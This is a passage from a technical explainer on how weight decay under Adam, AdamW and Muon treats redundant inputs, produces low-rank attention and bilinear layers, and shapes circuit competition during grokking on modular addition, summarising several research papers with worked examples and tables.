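| 0.1 | 10 | (10, −8.5) to (−8.5, 10) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4/3 | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.75) only | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.45, 0.45) |
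| 2 | 0.5 | none | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.375, 0.375) |

The limit alone forces an even split only when λ is 4/3 or more. Smaller values allow many splits, but the split still becomes even because the learning rates sum to infinity, so decay gradually removes the whole gap. AdamW also reaches the full total of 1.5 whenever the limit allows it, whereas the L2 penalty always shrinks the total.

Correlated inputs behave differently. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, where the target is x₁, an L2 penalty with λ = 0.1 gives weights of (0.725, 0.225). Under the conditions of the theorem, AdamW with the same λ ends at the unpenalised solution, (1, 0), because both weights are far below the limit of 10. With λ = 4/3, the limit falls to 0.75 and the solution becomes (0.75, 0.225). In this idealised case, AdamW spreads weight onto the near-copy x₂ only when the limit keeps the weight on x₁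 below 1.

Xie and Li tested the 1/λ limit on a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. With λ at 1 or 2, the largest weight approached the limit when m and v averaged over histories of equal or not too different length. With the common default settings it exceeded the limit, because ηλ was larger than the rate at which old gradients fade from v. At η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, ηλ is small enough to avoid this, but the limit is then 10, which is unlikely to matter. *On the $O(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{K^{1/4}})$ Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by $\ell_1$ Norm* (2025) notes that with small starting weights and λ = 0.01, the weights stay within the resulting limit of 100 in practice.

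### Copies on different scales

Adam's rescaling matters more when one input is a multiple of the other. In the earlier example, x₂ = 2x₁ and the target is x₁, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so plain gradient descent from zero moves w₂ twice as far and finishes at (0.2, 0.4), where x₂ contributes four-fifths of the prediction.

The factor of two doubles both m and √v, so it cancels in Adam's update. The weights move together and finish at (1/3, 1/3), where x₂ supplies two-thirds of the prediction. AdamW treats the rescaled copy like an exact one and gradually removes any gap between the weights. Adam with an L2 term, if it converges, reaches the ridge solution, in which w₂ is twice w₁.

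Adam works on each weight separately, so it is not rotation invariant, and the lower bounds of Ng and of Warmuth and colleagues don't apply to it. But its sign-like steps don't favour a single input either. The earlier example had two uncorrelated inputs, whose covariances with the target were 1 and, purely by chance, 0.1. Under Adam, both weights grow at the same speed. The second weight has fitted all of its noise by the time the first reaches 0.1, so stopping early doesn't help.

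### Noisy gradients and products of factors

Most training runs estimate gradients from small batches, and Xie and Li warn that weights are unlikely to reach the limit when these estimates are very noisy. In that case √v mainly measures the noise. If the noise has a steady typical size s, AdamW settles where the slope of the loss is −λsw. This is Loshchilov and Hutter's case of fixed gradient sizes, in which decay again behaves like an L2 penalty, with coefficient λs. At λ = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the coefficient is only 0.001. Two exact copies have the same s, so they get equal weights, and correlated inputs share weight as they do in ridge regression.

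The same reasoning changes the 2/κ rule for weights built from κ factors. The gradient of each factor, including its noise, is proportional to the product of the other factors, and Adam divides that product out. Training then settles where the slope of the loss has size λs|w|^(1/κ). This corresponds to a penalty with exponent 1 + 1/κ, the same as ReWA's when its adaptive step leaves out the multiplier. The exponent is 1.5 for two factors and 1.33 for three. Both are above 1, so decay spreads weight across copies, whereas an L2 penalty on the factors would leave the split undetermined with two factors and concentrate the weight in one copy with three. This calculation ignores the random movement that the noise causes.

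Even without decay or noise, Adam weakens the advantage of a larger starting weight. In the earlier example, gradient descent took two-factor weights on two copies from 0.01 and 0.03 to 0.25 and 0.75, preserving their ratio. When Adam moves every factor by equal steps, it preserves the difference between the factors, and the weights end at about 0.45 and 0.55.

### Filters that switch off under Adam

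An experiment on image classifiers seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained a network with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each layer contains filters, sets of weights that each detect one pattern across the image. Batch normalisation multiplies each filter's output by a trained scale, and they counted a filter as off when its scale fell below 0.001. The table shows each method at its lowest test error.

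| Method | CIFAR-10: filters off | Test error | CIFAR-100: filters off | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam with an L2 term | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam with separate decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| SGD with an L2 term | 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 37.4% |

Without a penalty, almost no filters switched off. SGD did switch off 27% of them on CIFAR-10 when the penalty was a hundred times stronger, but its error doubled to 21.8%. Deleting the inactive filters from the CIFAR-100 network trained with Adam and an L2 term removed 74% of its convolutional weights and left the error at 36.6%.

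Mehta and colleagues attribute the effect to two causes. Filters trained with Adam tended to respond to fewer images than those trained with SGD, for reasons they left open. A filter that rarely responds also rarely gets a gradient from the data, while either kind of decay acts on it at every step.

The second cause applies only to the L2 term. When the data gradient disappears, λw is all that remains, and Adam rescales it to a step of about η. With λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the L2 term brings a scale of 0.1 close to zero in about 100 steps once the earlier gradients have faded from Adam's averages. The separate decay in this experiment, which multiplies the scale by 1 − λ at each step, takes about 10,000 steps to reduce it by 63%.

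The effect weakened on harder tasks. On computer-generated pictures of objects, 70% of the filters switched off with plain backgrounds and 57% with cluttered ones. The effect vanished in this network on ImageNet with an L2 term. Decay removed filters because they seldom responded, and the experiment doesn't show that they duplicated the surviving filters. A network with fewer filters is quicker to inspect, but it may have lost its most specialised ones.

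### Muon and the largest singular value

Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon takes the running average of the gradient matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1, so the step is about the same size in each of those directions.

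Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved a counterpart to Xie and Li's theorem, showing that Muon with separate decay converges to KKT points of the original loss subject to every singular value being at most 1/λ. The proof allows noisy gradients and doesn't assume convergence, but it requires a smooth loss and learning rates that fall fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. The limit itself follows more simply, because if no update is larger than b, decay outweighs the update whenever the matrix is larger than b/λ. Without separate decay, the largest singular value drifts upward during training. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, traced this drift to growth in the size of the matrix's rows.

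Two identical inputs have identical columns in the gradient matrix, and Muon's rescaling keeps those columns identical. The gap between the inputs' weights therefore shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. With a single output, the weight matrix has only one singular value, which is the norm of the weights. If the weights on two copies must add up to 1.5, the norm is 1.5 with all the weight on one copy and 1.06 with an even split, so limiting the norm to 1.06 would force the even split.

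When x₂ = 2x₁, Muon's steps keep the 1-to-2 ratio of plain gradient descent, unlike Adam's. More generally, rotating the inputs rotates Muon's updates with them. A network with a fully connected first layer, trained with Muon from random weights whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, is therefore rotation invariant and subject to the same lower bounds as one trained with gradient descent.

Equal steps in every direction also affect which redundant features a network uses. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added a bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, in a position that depended on the digit, so either the digit's shape or the pixel was enough to predict the label. They trained networks with SGD and Muon, then tested them on pictures in which the shape and the pixel disagreed. The SGD network learned the shape first and relied on it more,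 while the Muon network learned both features early and relied more on the pixel. On pictures without the pixel, SGD did better when the pixel used in training was dimmer, and Muon did better when it was brighter. These experiments don't isolate the effect of weight decay.

### How far the theory covers real training

The result for exact copies requires only that the copies have identical gradients, so it holds in real training runs. The limit on the largest weight is less certain. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes that there is no proof that AdamW converges to the solution of the problem with this limit, because the usual proof needs a quantity that always falls during training, and nobody has found one for AdamW.

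The comparison with sign descent also has exceptions, even without decay. When a linear classifier separates its training data perfectly, its weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Gradient descent settles on the direction that best separates the data for a given sum of squared weights, while full-batch Adam settles on the direction that best separates it for a given largest absolute weight. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, constructed datasets where Adam with one example per step provably settles on the gradient descent direction. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that with a constant learning rate and more than two layers, the final direction can depend on the starting weights. Their proof covers deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function between layers.

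Work on language models suggests that weight decay affects training loss mainly by controlling the size of the weights. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model using AdamW with λ = 0.1. They then repeated the run without decay, adjusting the learning rate so that its ratio to the norm of the weights matched the first run. The two loss curves differed by an average of 0.0048, compared with at least 0.011 when the random seed was changed.

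Liu and colleagues claim only that the loss matches, not the weights. If the inputs included exact copies of a feature, the weights would differ, because the gap between the copies' weights would shrink in the run with decay and persist in the run without it. Two models with the same loss curve can therefore divide weight among redundant inputs differently.

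## Attention and bilinear layers: fewer directions, not fewer weights

A transformer's attention layers multiply trained matrices together, pairing a key matrix with a query matrix and a value matrix with an output matrix. An L2 penalty on the two matrices in a pair acts as an L1 penalty on the strengths of the separate directions in their product. The penalty can therefore remove entire directions without reducing the number of nonzero weights, because each remaining direction may involve every coordinate.

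### Why only the product matters

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector x of d_model numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. In each head, a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K each turn a token's vector into a shorter one of d_k numbers. The score that decides how much token i takes from token j is the dot product of W_Q xᵢ and W_K xⱼ, which equals

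xⱼᵀ (W_KᵀW_Q) xᵢ.

Attention scores depend on the key and query matrices only through the product W_KᵀW_Q. Likewise, the output and value matrices affect what the head copies from one token to another only through their product.

The inner dimension d_k limits the rank of both products, which is the number of independent directions each can use. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) trained a language model with a d_model of 756 and a d_k of 64, so each product was a 756 × 756 matrix with a rank of at most 64.

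### From squared weights to singular values

Write a product as W = ABᵀ, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be the jth columns of A and B. Then W is a sum of d_k terms, a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + …, each of which reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another. By the two-factor inequality, the L2 penalty on A and B is at least λ times the total strength of these terms:

(λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ λ(‖a₁‖·‖b₁‖ + ‖a₂‖·‖b₂‖ + …).

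Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Many different sums give the same W, and the cheapest one comes from its singular value decomposition, in which the reading directions are perpendicular to one another and so are the writing directions. The strengths of its terms are the singular values of W, and their sum is the nuclear norm. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let U and V be matrices whose columns are the writing and reading directions of the decomposition. The nuclear norm equals the sum of the diagonal entries of UᵀWV.
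2. Substituting W = ABᵀ turns this into the sum of the dot products (Uᵀaⱼ)·(Vᵀbⱼ).
3. Multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot lengthen a vector, so each dot product is at most ‖aⱼ‖·‖bⱼ‖.

The smallest L2 penalty for a given W is therefore λ times its nuclear norm, and reaching it takes one inner dimension per nonzero singular value. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima of the L2-penalised problem correspond to those of the nuclear-norm problem. If d_k is less than d_model, the nuclear-norm problem must also limit the rank of W to d_k.

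In a diagonal linear network, each weight has its own pair of factors, so an L2 penalty on the factors acts as an L1 penalty on the weights. In attention, the entries of W share factors, so the L1 penalty applies to the singular values of W instead.

Kobayashi and colleagues worked out the effect of an L2 penalty on a linear network that trains a product of two matrices, with uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. Training subtracts λ from each singular value of the target matrix and sets any that are no larger than λ to zero. If a single matrix is trained instead, the same penalty divides every singular value by 1 + λ and removes none. The table gives the results for λ = 0.4.

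| Singular value of the target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The penalty on the factors equals the nuclear norm only when A and B are balanced, meaning AᵀA = BᵀB. Under gradient descent with very small steps, AᵀA − BᵀB shrinks as e^(−2λt), as the corresponding difference does for single weights. The pressure towards low rank can therefore begin long before training converges.

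### A dense matrix can cost as little as a sparse one

Low rank is different from having few nonzero entries. The table compares three 2 × 2 matrices, each with squared entries that add up to 1.

| Matrix | Nonzero entries | Rank | Nuclear norm | Sum of absolute entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every position | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in one position, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

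The first matrix is the outer product of (0.71, 0.71) with itself, and the second is the outer product of (1, 0) with itself. In both cases, the squared entries of the factors add up to 2, so weight decay penalises both equally. An entrywise L1 penalty would be twice as large for the first as for the second. It would also be larger for the first than for the diagonal matrix, whereas the nuclear norm is smaller for the first because that matrix uses only one direction.

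The nuclear norm is rotation invariant, so it cannot favour directions that line up with single coordinates. Rotating the inner dimensions of A and B together leaves both their product and the L2 penalty unchanged, so a single row of W_Q need not have any meaning by itself.

With redundant features, a dense matrix can have a lower penalty than a sparse one. Suppose each token's vector contains k copies of a feature, and the score should be the product of that feature's values in the two tokens. A single entry of 1 gives the right score and has a nuclear norm of 1. Spreading the weight evenly over all k² pairs of copies makes each entry 1/k² and reduces the nuclear norm to 1/k. With ten copies, the matrix with the lowest penalty has 100 nonzero entries and a tenth of the single-entry matrix's penalty. An entrywise L1 penalty would be the same for both.

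### Rank in trained transformers

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the theory on transformers trained with AdamW. They measured rank as the smallest share of singular values that adds up to 95% of the total. In a two-layer model that had to recall which tokens appeared together, stronger decay lowered the rank of both products and balanced the factors sooner. They then trained the 125-million-parameter language model on the Pile, a large collection of text, and a vision transformer on ImageNet, varying the decay only in the attention layers of both. Stronger decay again lowered the rank, and the common setting of λ = 0.1 noticeably reduced it compared with no decay.

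The theory behind these AdamW results is incomplete. Kobayashi and colleagues show that AdamW can settle at the same point as an L2 penalty with coefficient λε, where ε is the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. But their language model used ε = 10⁻⁸, so at λ = 0.1 that coefficient is only 10⁻⁹. Noisy gradients more likely explain the results. With one pair of factors per weight, Adam's rescaling makes decay spread weight instead of acting like L1. In attention, each singular direction usually mixes many inner dimensions, so Adam rescales strong and weak directions by similar amounts, which would leave the nuclear-norm effect largely intact.

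In the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 2, the factors were close to balanced, and the L2 and nuclear-norm penalties were nearly equal. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that weight decay was responsible, because wide random matrices on the same scale are nearly balanced before training starts.

Kobayashi and colleagues say that lower rank can damage language models, but they measured little damage. The table gives some of their perplexities, which measure prediction error (lower is better). Feed-forward layers are the layers between the attention layers.

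| Decay in feed-forward layers | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

In every row, attention decay of 0.1 was better than none, and raising it to 0.25 lost some or all of the gain. Standard errors were 0.01 to 0.03. Prediction can therefore improve while rank falls somewhat, though the experiment changed the size of the weights as well as their rank.

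A larger study, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found much less rank reduction at the usual setting of λ = 0.1, where the attention products of OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion parameters had nearly full rank. At λ = 1, the rank of the key-query product fell by about half, but that of the value-output product hardly changed. In Llama-2 models, the value-output rank stayed stable up to λ = 1 and collapsed at higher values, where performance also dropped sharply. Validation loss in the OLMo-2 models was lowest at λ = 0.6, so here too lower rank accompanied better prediction up to a point.

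Part of the disagreement may come from how long decay acted. The Pile run took about 100,000 steps at learning rates of up to 0.001, while the OLMo-2 runs took about 14,000 steps at up to 0.0004. At the same λ, the cumulative effect of decay was roughly 18 times larger in the Pile run. But the fully trained OLMo-2 model of that size also has nearly full-rank attention products, so training length can't be the whole explanation.

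### Normalised queries and direct penalties on rank

Many newer transformers rescale each query and key to a standard length before computing the score. Halving W_Q then doesn't change the scores, so decay can shrink the matrix without removing any direction. The scores also no longer depend only on W_KᵀW_Q, so the nuclear-norm argument doesn't apply.

Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, compared ordinary decay with a nuclear-norm-like decay applied directly to each matrix, using a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 97. Li measured the effective rank of the query and key matrices as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The effective rank fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps under the direct penalty, but stayed at about 25 under ordinary decay. The model with the direct penalty also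 reached 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, when the other was still below 50%. This is a preliminary result on one task, and Li has not shown that the fall in rank caused the better accuracy.

*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) penalises the nuclear norm of each weight matrix in language models of 124 million to 500 million parameters. At the same validation loss, these models were easier to compress into low-rank form than models trained with standard weight decay. Developers who want low-rank matrices can therefore use this penalty instead of relying on the indirect effect of L2 on factors.

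### When the product behaves as if under L2

The nuclear norm describes the cheapest pair of factors for a given product. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, instead calculated how probable each product is when the entries of W_Q and W_K are independent and normally distributed. A normal distribution is the Bayesian counterpart of an L2 penalty, since the logarithm of its density falls with the square of the weight. The negative logarithm of the product's probability then acts as a penalty on the product. For each singular value σ, it is

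(d_k/2)·[r − 1 + ln(2/(1 + r))], where r = √(1 + (σ/σ*)²).

When σ is well below the crossover value σ*, this grows with σ², like an L2 penalty. Well above σ*, it grows almost in proportion to σ, like the nuclear norm. The L2-like behaviour arises because each entry of the product is a sum of d_k random terms. With enough terms, that sum is approximately normal, as an entry of a single matrix would be under L2.

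Lavie and colleagues estimate that a typical singular value is 2√(d_model/d_k) times the crossover value. Tightening or loosening the prior on the weights scales both values by the same factor, so their ratio depends only on d_model and d_k. The last column below uses their formula to compare the penalty on two singular values, each half the typical size, with the penalty on one of typical size.

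| Inner dimension | Typical value ÷ crossover | Relative cost of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 64, with d_model = 756 | 6.9 | 0.77 |
| Equal to d_model | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 100 times d_model | 0.2 | 0.50 |

An exact L2 penalty would give 0.50, and an exact nuclear-norm penalty would give 1.00. A head of ordinary size falls about midway between them, and the product behaves as it would under ordinary L2 only when the inner dimension is far larger than d_model. Singular values that the data push well above the typical size behave more as they would under the nuclear norm.

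The two analyses are compatible. Training that settles at a minimum of the penalised loss finds the factors of W with the smallest L2 penalty, and adding inner dimensions beyond the rank of W doesn't change that penalty. The Bayesian calculation includes every pair of factors, even those with larger penalties, which are more numerous when d_k is large. Real training is noisy but doesn't sample weights from the distribution in that calculation, so the crossover is only a rough guide to when noise might weaken the preference for low rank.

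Lavie and colleagues also use the result to assess a common simplification in theoretical work, replacing W_KᵀW_Q with one trained matrix. This is accurate for the weights only when d_k is much larger than d_model, but it is accurate for the pattern of attention between tokens whenever both dimensions are much larger than the number of tokens.

### Weight decay and input noise in bilinear layers

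Bilinear layers allow a more direct test of how low rank affects interpretability. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, with no activation function such as ReLU. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) show that any output of such a layer equals xᵀQx, where x is the input and Q is a symmetric matrix they can compute from the weights alone. They split Q into perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v adds μ(v·x)² to the output, where μ is its eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero add little.

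They trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits, varying the weight decay and the amount of random noise added to the pixels. To count important eigenvectors, they divided the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. This gives 4 for four equal values and 1 for a single nonzero value. They applied the same formula to the entries of each of the top five eigenvectors to get its effective number of pixels.

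Stronger weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors but did not make each one sparser. Input noise made the eigenvectors sparser and seemed to increase the number of important ones, though this second effect is less certain. According to the main text, noise lowered the rank, but the measurements in the appendix show that it raised the rank.

The result for weight decay fits the behaviour of ReLU neurons, where the penalty selects between units but spreads weight within them. The selection may be stronger here because a unit's contribution is a product of three trained parts, its two lists of input weights and its output weights. By the 2/κ rule, the L2 penalty on two half-sized copies of a unit is 1.26 times the penalty on one whole unit. Within a unit, the penalty doesn't favour using fewer pixels. Pearce and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used AdamW,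 under which the rule may not hold.

The Gaussian noise had no preferred direction either, so the sparser eigenvectors probably result partly from the images themselves. Without regularisation, the classifiers put weight on outlying pixels that are rarely active in the training images. Noise makes those pixels unreliable, while the pixels that form a digit's strokes remain useful.

### Reading a few dense directions

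Low rank helps most when someone can recognise a whole direction at once. In the digit classifiers, each eigenvector is a picture, and the top ones resembled strokes or whole digits. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. When Pearce and colleagues trained the network again, the top eigenvectors were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). Weight decay removed the long tail of unimportant eigenvalues, which greatly reduced the work of analysing a whole model.

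An attention product of rank 3 leaves three pairs of directions to interpret instead of 64, but each direction is a list of 756 numbers, all of which may be nonzero. To work out what such directions represent, Pearce and colleagues compared them with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activity using a few features at a time. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found two eigenvectors that largely explained how a negation such as "not" makes the model switch from expecting a negative next word to expecting a positive one. An approximation using only these two had a correlation of 0.66 with the corresponding feature's actual activity. They cherry-picked this example, but in three language models, two eigenvectors were enough for most features to reach a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

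The eigenvectors need not match the features a reader wants to find, because eigenvectors are perpendicular and features may overlap. Suppose an output is (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², where f₁ and f₂ are feature directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.6. The eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4, so each mixes both features. A nuclear-norm penalty that subtracts 0.4 from each eigenvalue would remove the second eigenvector. The layer would then have a single direction to read, but its output would no longer distinguish the two features.

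## Networks that learn modular addition: competing circuits and repeated frequencies

Whole circuits can be redundant, just as single weights can. A network may contain one circuit that memorises its training examples and another that computes the answers, and either would fit the training data. In a simple model, an L2 penalty either spreads weight over both circuits or puts it all on the more efficient one, depending on κ. Small networks trained on modular addition only partly match this model. Some settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Those that compute the answers repeat the same calculation at several frequencies, although one would be enough to rank the right answer first.

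### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 20 + 8 is 5 modulo 23, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. A network trained on this task receives two numbers, a and b, and gives each of the p possible answers a score, called a logit. With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs, and researchers usually train on some of them and test on the rest.

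In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. The sum of squared weights fell as the generalising mechanism formed, and fell faster when test accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks did not grok.

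By examining the weights, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, places the number a on a circle at an angle of 2πka/p. The frequency k is how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 go around the circle.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b into those of the angle for a + b.
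3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a logit of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.
4. The network repeats this for several values of k and adds up the results.

Only frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 are distinct, because higher ones repeat the same cosines. This gives 56 distinct frequencies when p = 113 and 11 when p = 23.

### The norm of a circuit

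Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay in grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The network learns to memorise first. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning it produces logits of the same size with a smaller parameter norm. Weight decay then gradually shifts weight towards it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents grokking this way.

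Suppose a circuit has a norm of P when its strength is 1. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. To give the circuit a strength of w, you therefore multiply its parameters by w^(1/κ), and its norm becomes

w^(1/κ) · P.

An L2 penalty is proportional to the square of this, w^(2/κ)·P². The exponent 2/κ is the same as for a single weight built from κ factors, but the penalty also depends on the circuit's efficiency.

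Theorem D.4 in the paper by Varma and colleagues says how the penalty divides strength among several circuits. It assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training data, and it adds up their squared norms as if they shared no parameters. The training loss then depends only on their total strength, so the penalty alone determines the division:

- If κ is below 2, every circuit gets some weight, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).
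- If κ is 2 or more, every circuit except the most efficient gets zero.

As with single weights, the reason is how fast the penalty rises. For a circuit of strength w, it rises at a rate proportional to P²·w^(2/κ − 1). When κ is below 2, the best division makes this rate equal for all the circuits.

### Two circuits with norms of 1 and 2

Suppose the generalising circuit has P = 1, the memorising circuit has P = 2, and their strengths, g and m, must add up to 1. At κ = 1, the penalty is proportional to g² + 4m². The two rates are equal when 2g = 8m, so g = 0.8 and m = 0.2. The table compares this split with the two extremes for three values of κ.

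| κ | Penalty | All on the efficient circuit | Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 | All on the other circuit | Best shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g² + 4m² | 1 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 2 | g + 4m | 1 | 1.60 | 4 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | g^(2/3) + 4m^(2/3) | 1 | 2.23 | 4 | 1 and 0 |

At κ = 2 the penalty selects one circuit only because the circuits differ in efficiency, much as the lasso drops the weaker of two unequal inputs. If the circuits were equally efficient, the penalty at κ = 2 would be the same however the output was split between them, but at κ = 3 it would still select one.

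The theorem describes the lowest possible total loss, which training may not reach. At κ = 3, putting all the weight on the memorising circuit is a local minimum. Shifting weight to the generalising circuit raises the penalty until that circuit has 1/65 of the total, then lowers it. A network that memorised first could therefore get stuck at this minimum, like a three-factor weight trapped at zero. In this model, strong selection would make grokking less likely.

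### What the simulation builds in

Varma and colleagues illustrated their explanation with a small simulation in which both circuits were fixed lookup tables. The generalising table gave the right answer for every input, while the memorising table gave right answers on the training inputs and wrong answers with high confidence on the test inputs. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each table.

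The simulation thus assumed most of what the theory has to explain. Varma and colleagues set the norms to 1 and 2 and chose κ = 1.2, for which the theorem gives shares of 8/9 and 1/9. They wrote each strength as a product of two trained numbers only to control how fast it grew, and a small starting value made the generalising circuit slow to learn. They put the penalty on the formula for the norm, not on the two trained numbers, so the two-factor rule does not apply.

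With these settings, the simulation produced grokking. The generalising circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then largely replaced the memorising one. When Varma and colleagues raised the generalising circuit's norm to 4, making it the less efficient of the two, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss. Differences in efficiency and speed are therefore enough to produce grokking, but we can't determine from the simulation which value of κ describes a real network.

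The simulation also treats all test inputs alike, so its test accuracy is 100% if the generalising circuit is the stronger of the two and 0% if it is the weaker. No division of weight between the circuits could produce the 83% test accuracy that one real network ended with.

### Evenly matched circuits

Testing the theorem on a real network requires two circuits of about the same efficiency. Varma and colleagues argue that the number of training examples controls their relative efficiency, because each new example increases the norm needed for memorisation but not for the generalising circuit. In their measurements, networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits as the dataset grew, while networks that generalised did not. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits should be equally efficient.

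For a network trained at that size, the theorem predicts that if κ is below 2, the circuits will share the weight equally and test accuracy will be middling. If κ is above 2, it predicts that one circuit will take over, leaving test accuracy either close to 100% or very low.

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, with ten random starts for each size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended with only partial generalisation, which they call semi-grokking. In the run they show in detail, test accuracy spiked several times and then settled at 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully.

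A second experiment also suggests that the penalty spreads weight across both circuits. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already generalised and trained them further on small subsets of the data. On the smallest subsets, the networks went back to memorising. At intermediate sizes, the ratio between the two circuits' logits changed smoothly with subset size, over six orders of magnitude, whereas it should have jumped if the penalty selected one circuit. Final test accuracy also hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theorem implies, because the penalty coefficient does not appear in the formula for each circuit's share.

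Varma and colleagues therefore interpret their networks using the κ < 2 case. But this is hard to reconcile with their definition of κ as the number of layers. The main path through a one-layer transformer multiplies six trained matrices: the embedding, the value and output matrices of attention, the two feed-forward matrices and the final output matrix. Counting each as a layer would give κ = 6, for which the model predicts strong selection.

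The smooth change in the ratio allows a rough estimate of κ. In the model, the ratio of the two strengths depends on the ratio of the norms raised to the power 2κ/(2 − κ). A millionfold change in the strength ratio would require a thousandfold change in the norm ratio at κ = 1, but only about a 2.2-fold change at κ = 1.8. If the model applies at all, κ is probably just under 2. The logit measurements are crude, though, and Varma and colleagues warn that they tend to overstate the generalising circuit.

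A more likely explanation is that the two circuits overlap. Both use the same embedding and output matrices, so their squared norms don't simply add. Copies of a ReLU neuron that share all their connections don't increase the penalty at any depth, and circuits that share some weights should fall between that case and the theorem's. Memorisation may also consist of many small circuits that each cover a few training pairs. The penalty could then remove some and leave others, which would give partial accuracy even if it selected strongly in each case.

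The test is also weaker because the transformers used AdamW, whose decay is not an L2 penalty. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised completely with longer training, in which case those mixtures were only slow transitions. Semi-grokking is therefore evidence against reading κ as a count of layers, but it doesn't establish that the penalty favours a permanent mixture.

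The theory also doesn't fully explain grokking, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar but weaker bias towards efficient circuits.

### How many frequencies a transformer uses

The generalising circuit also contains redundancy. The transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied in most detail used five of the 56 frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four more networks, trained from different random starts, each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. According to Varma and colleagues, a network typically keeps the frequencies that were strongest in its random starting weights.

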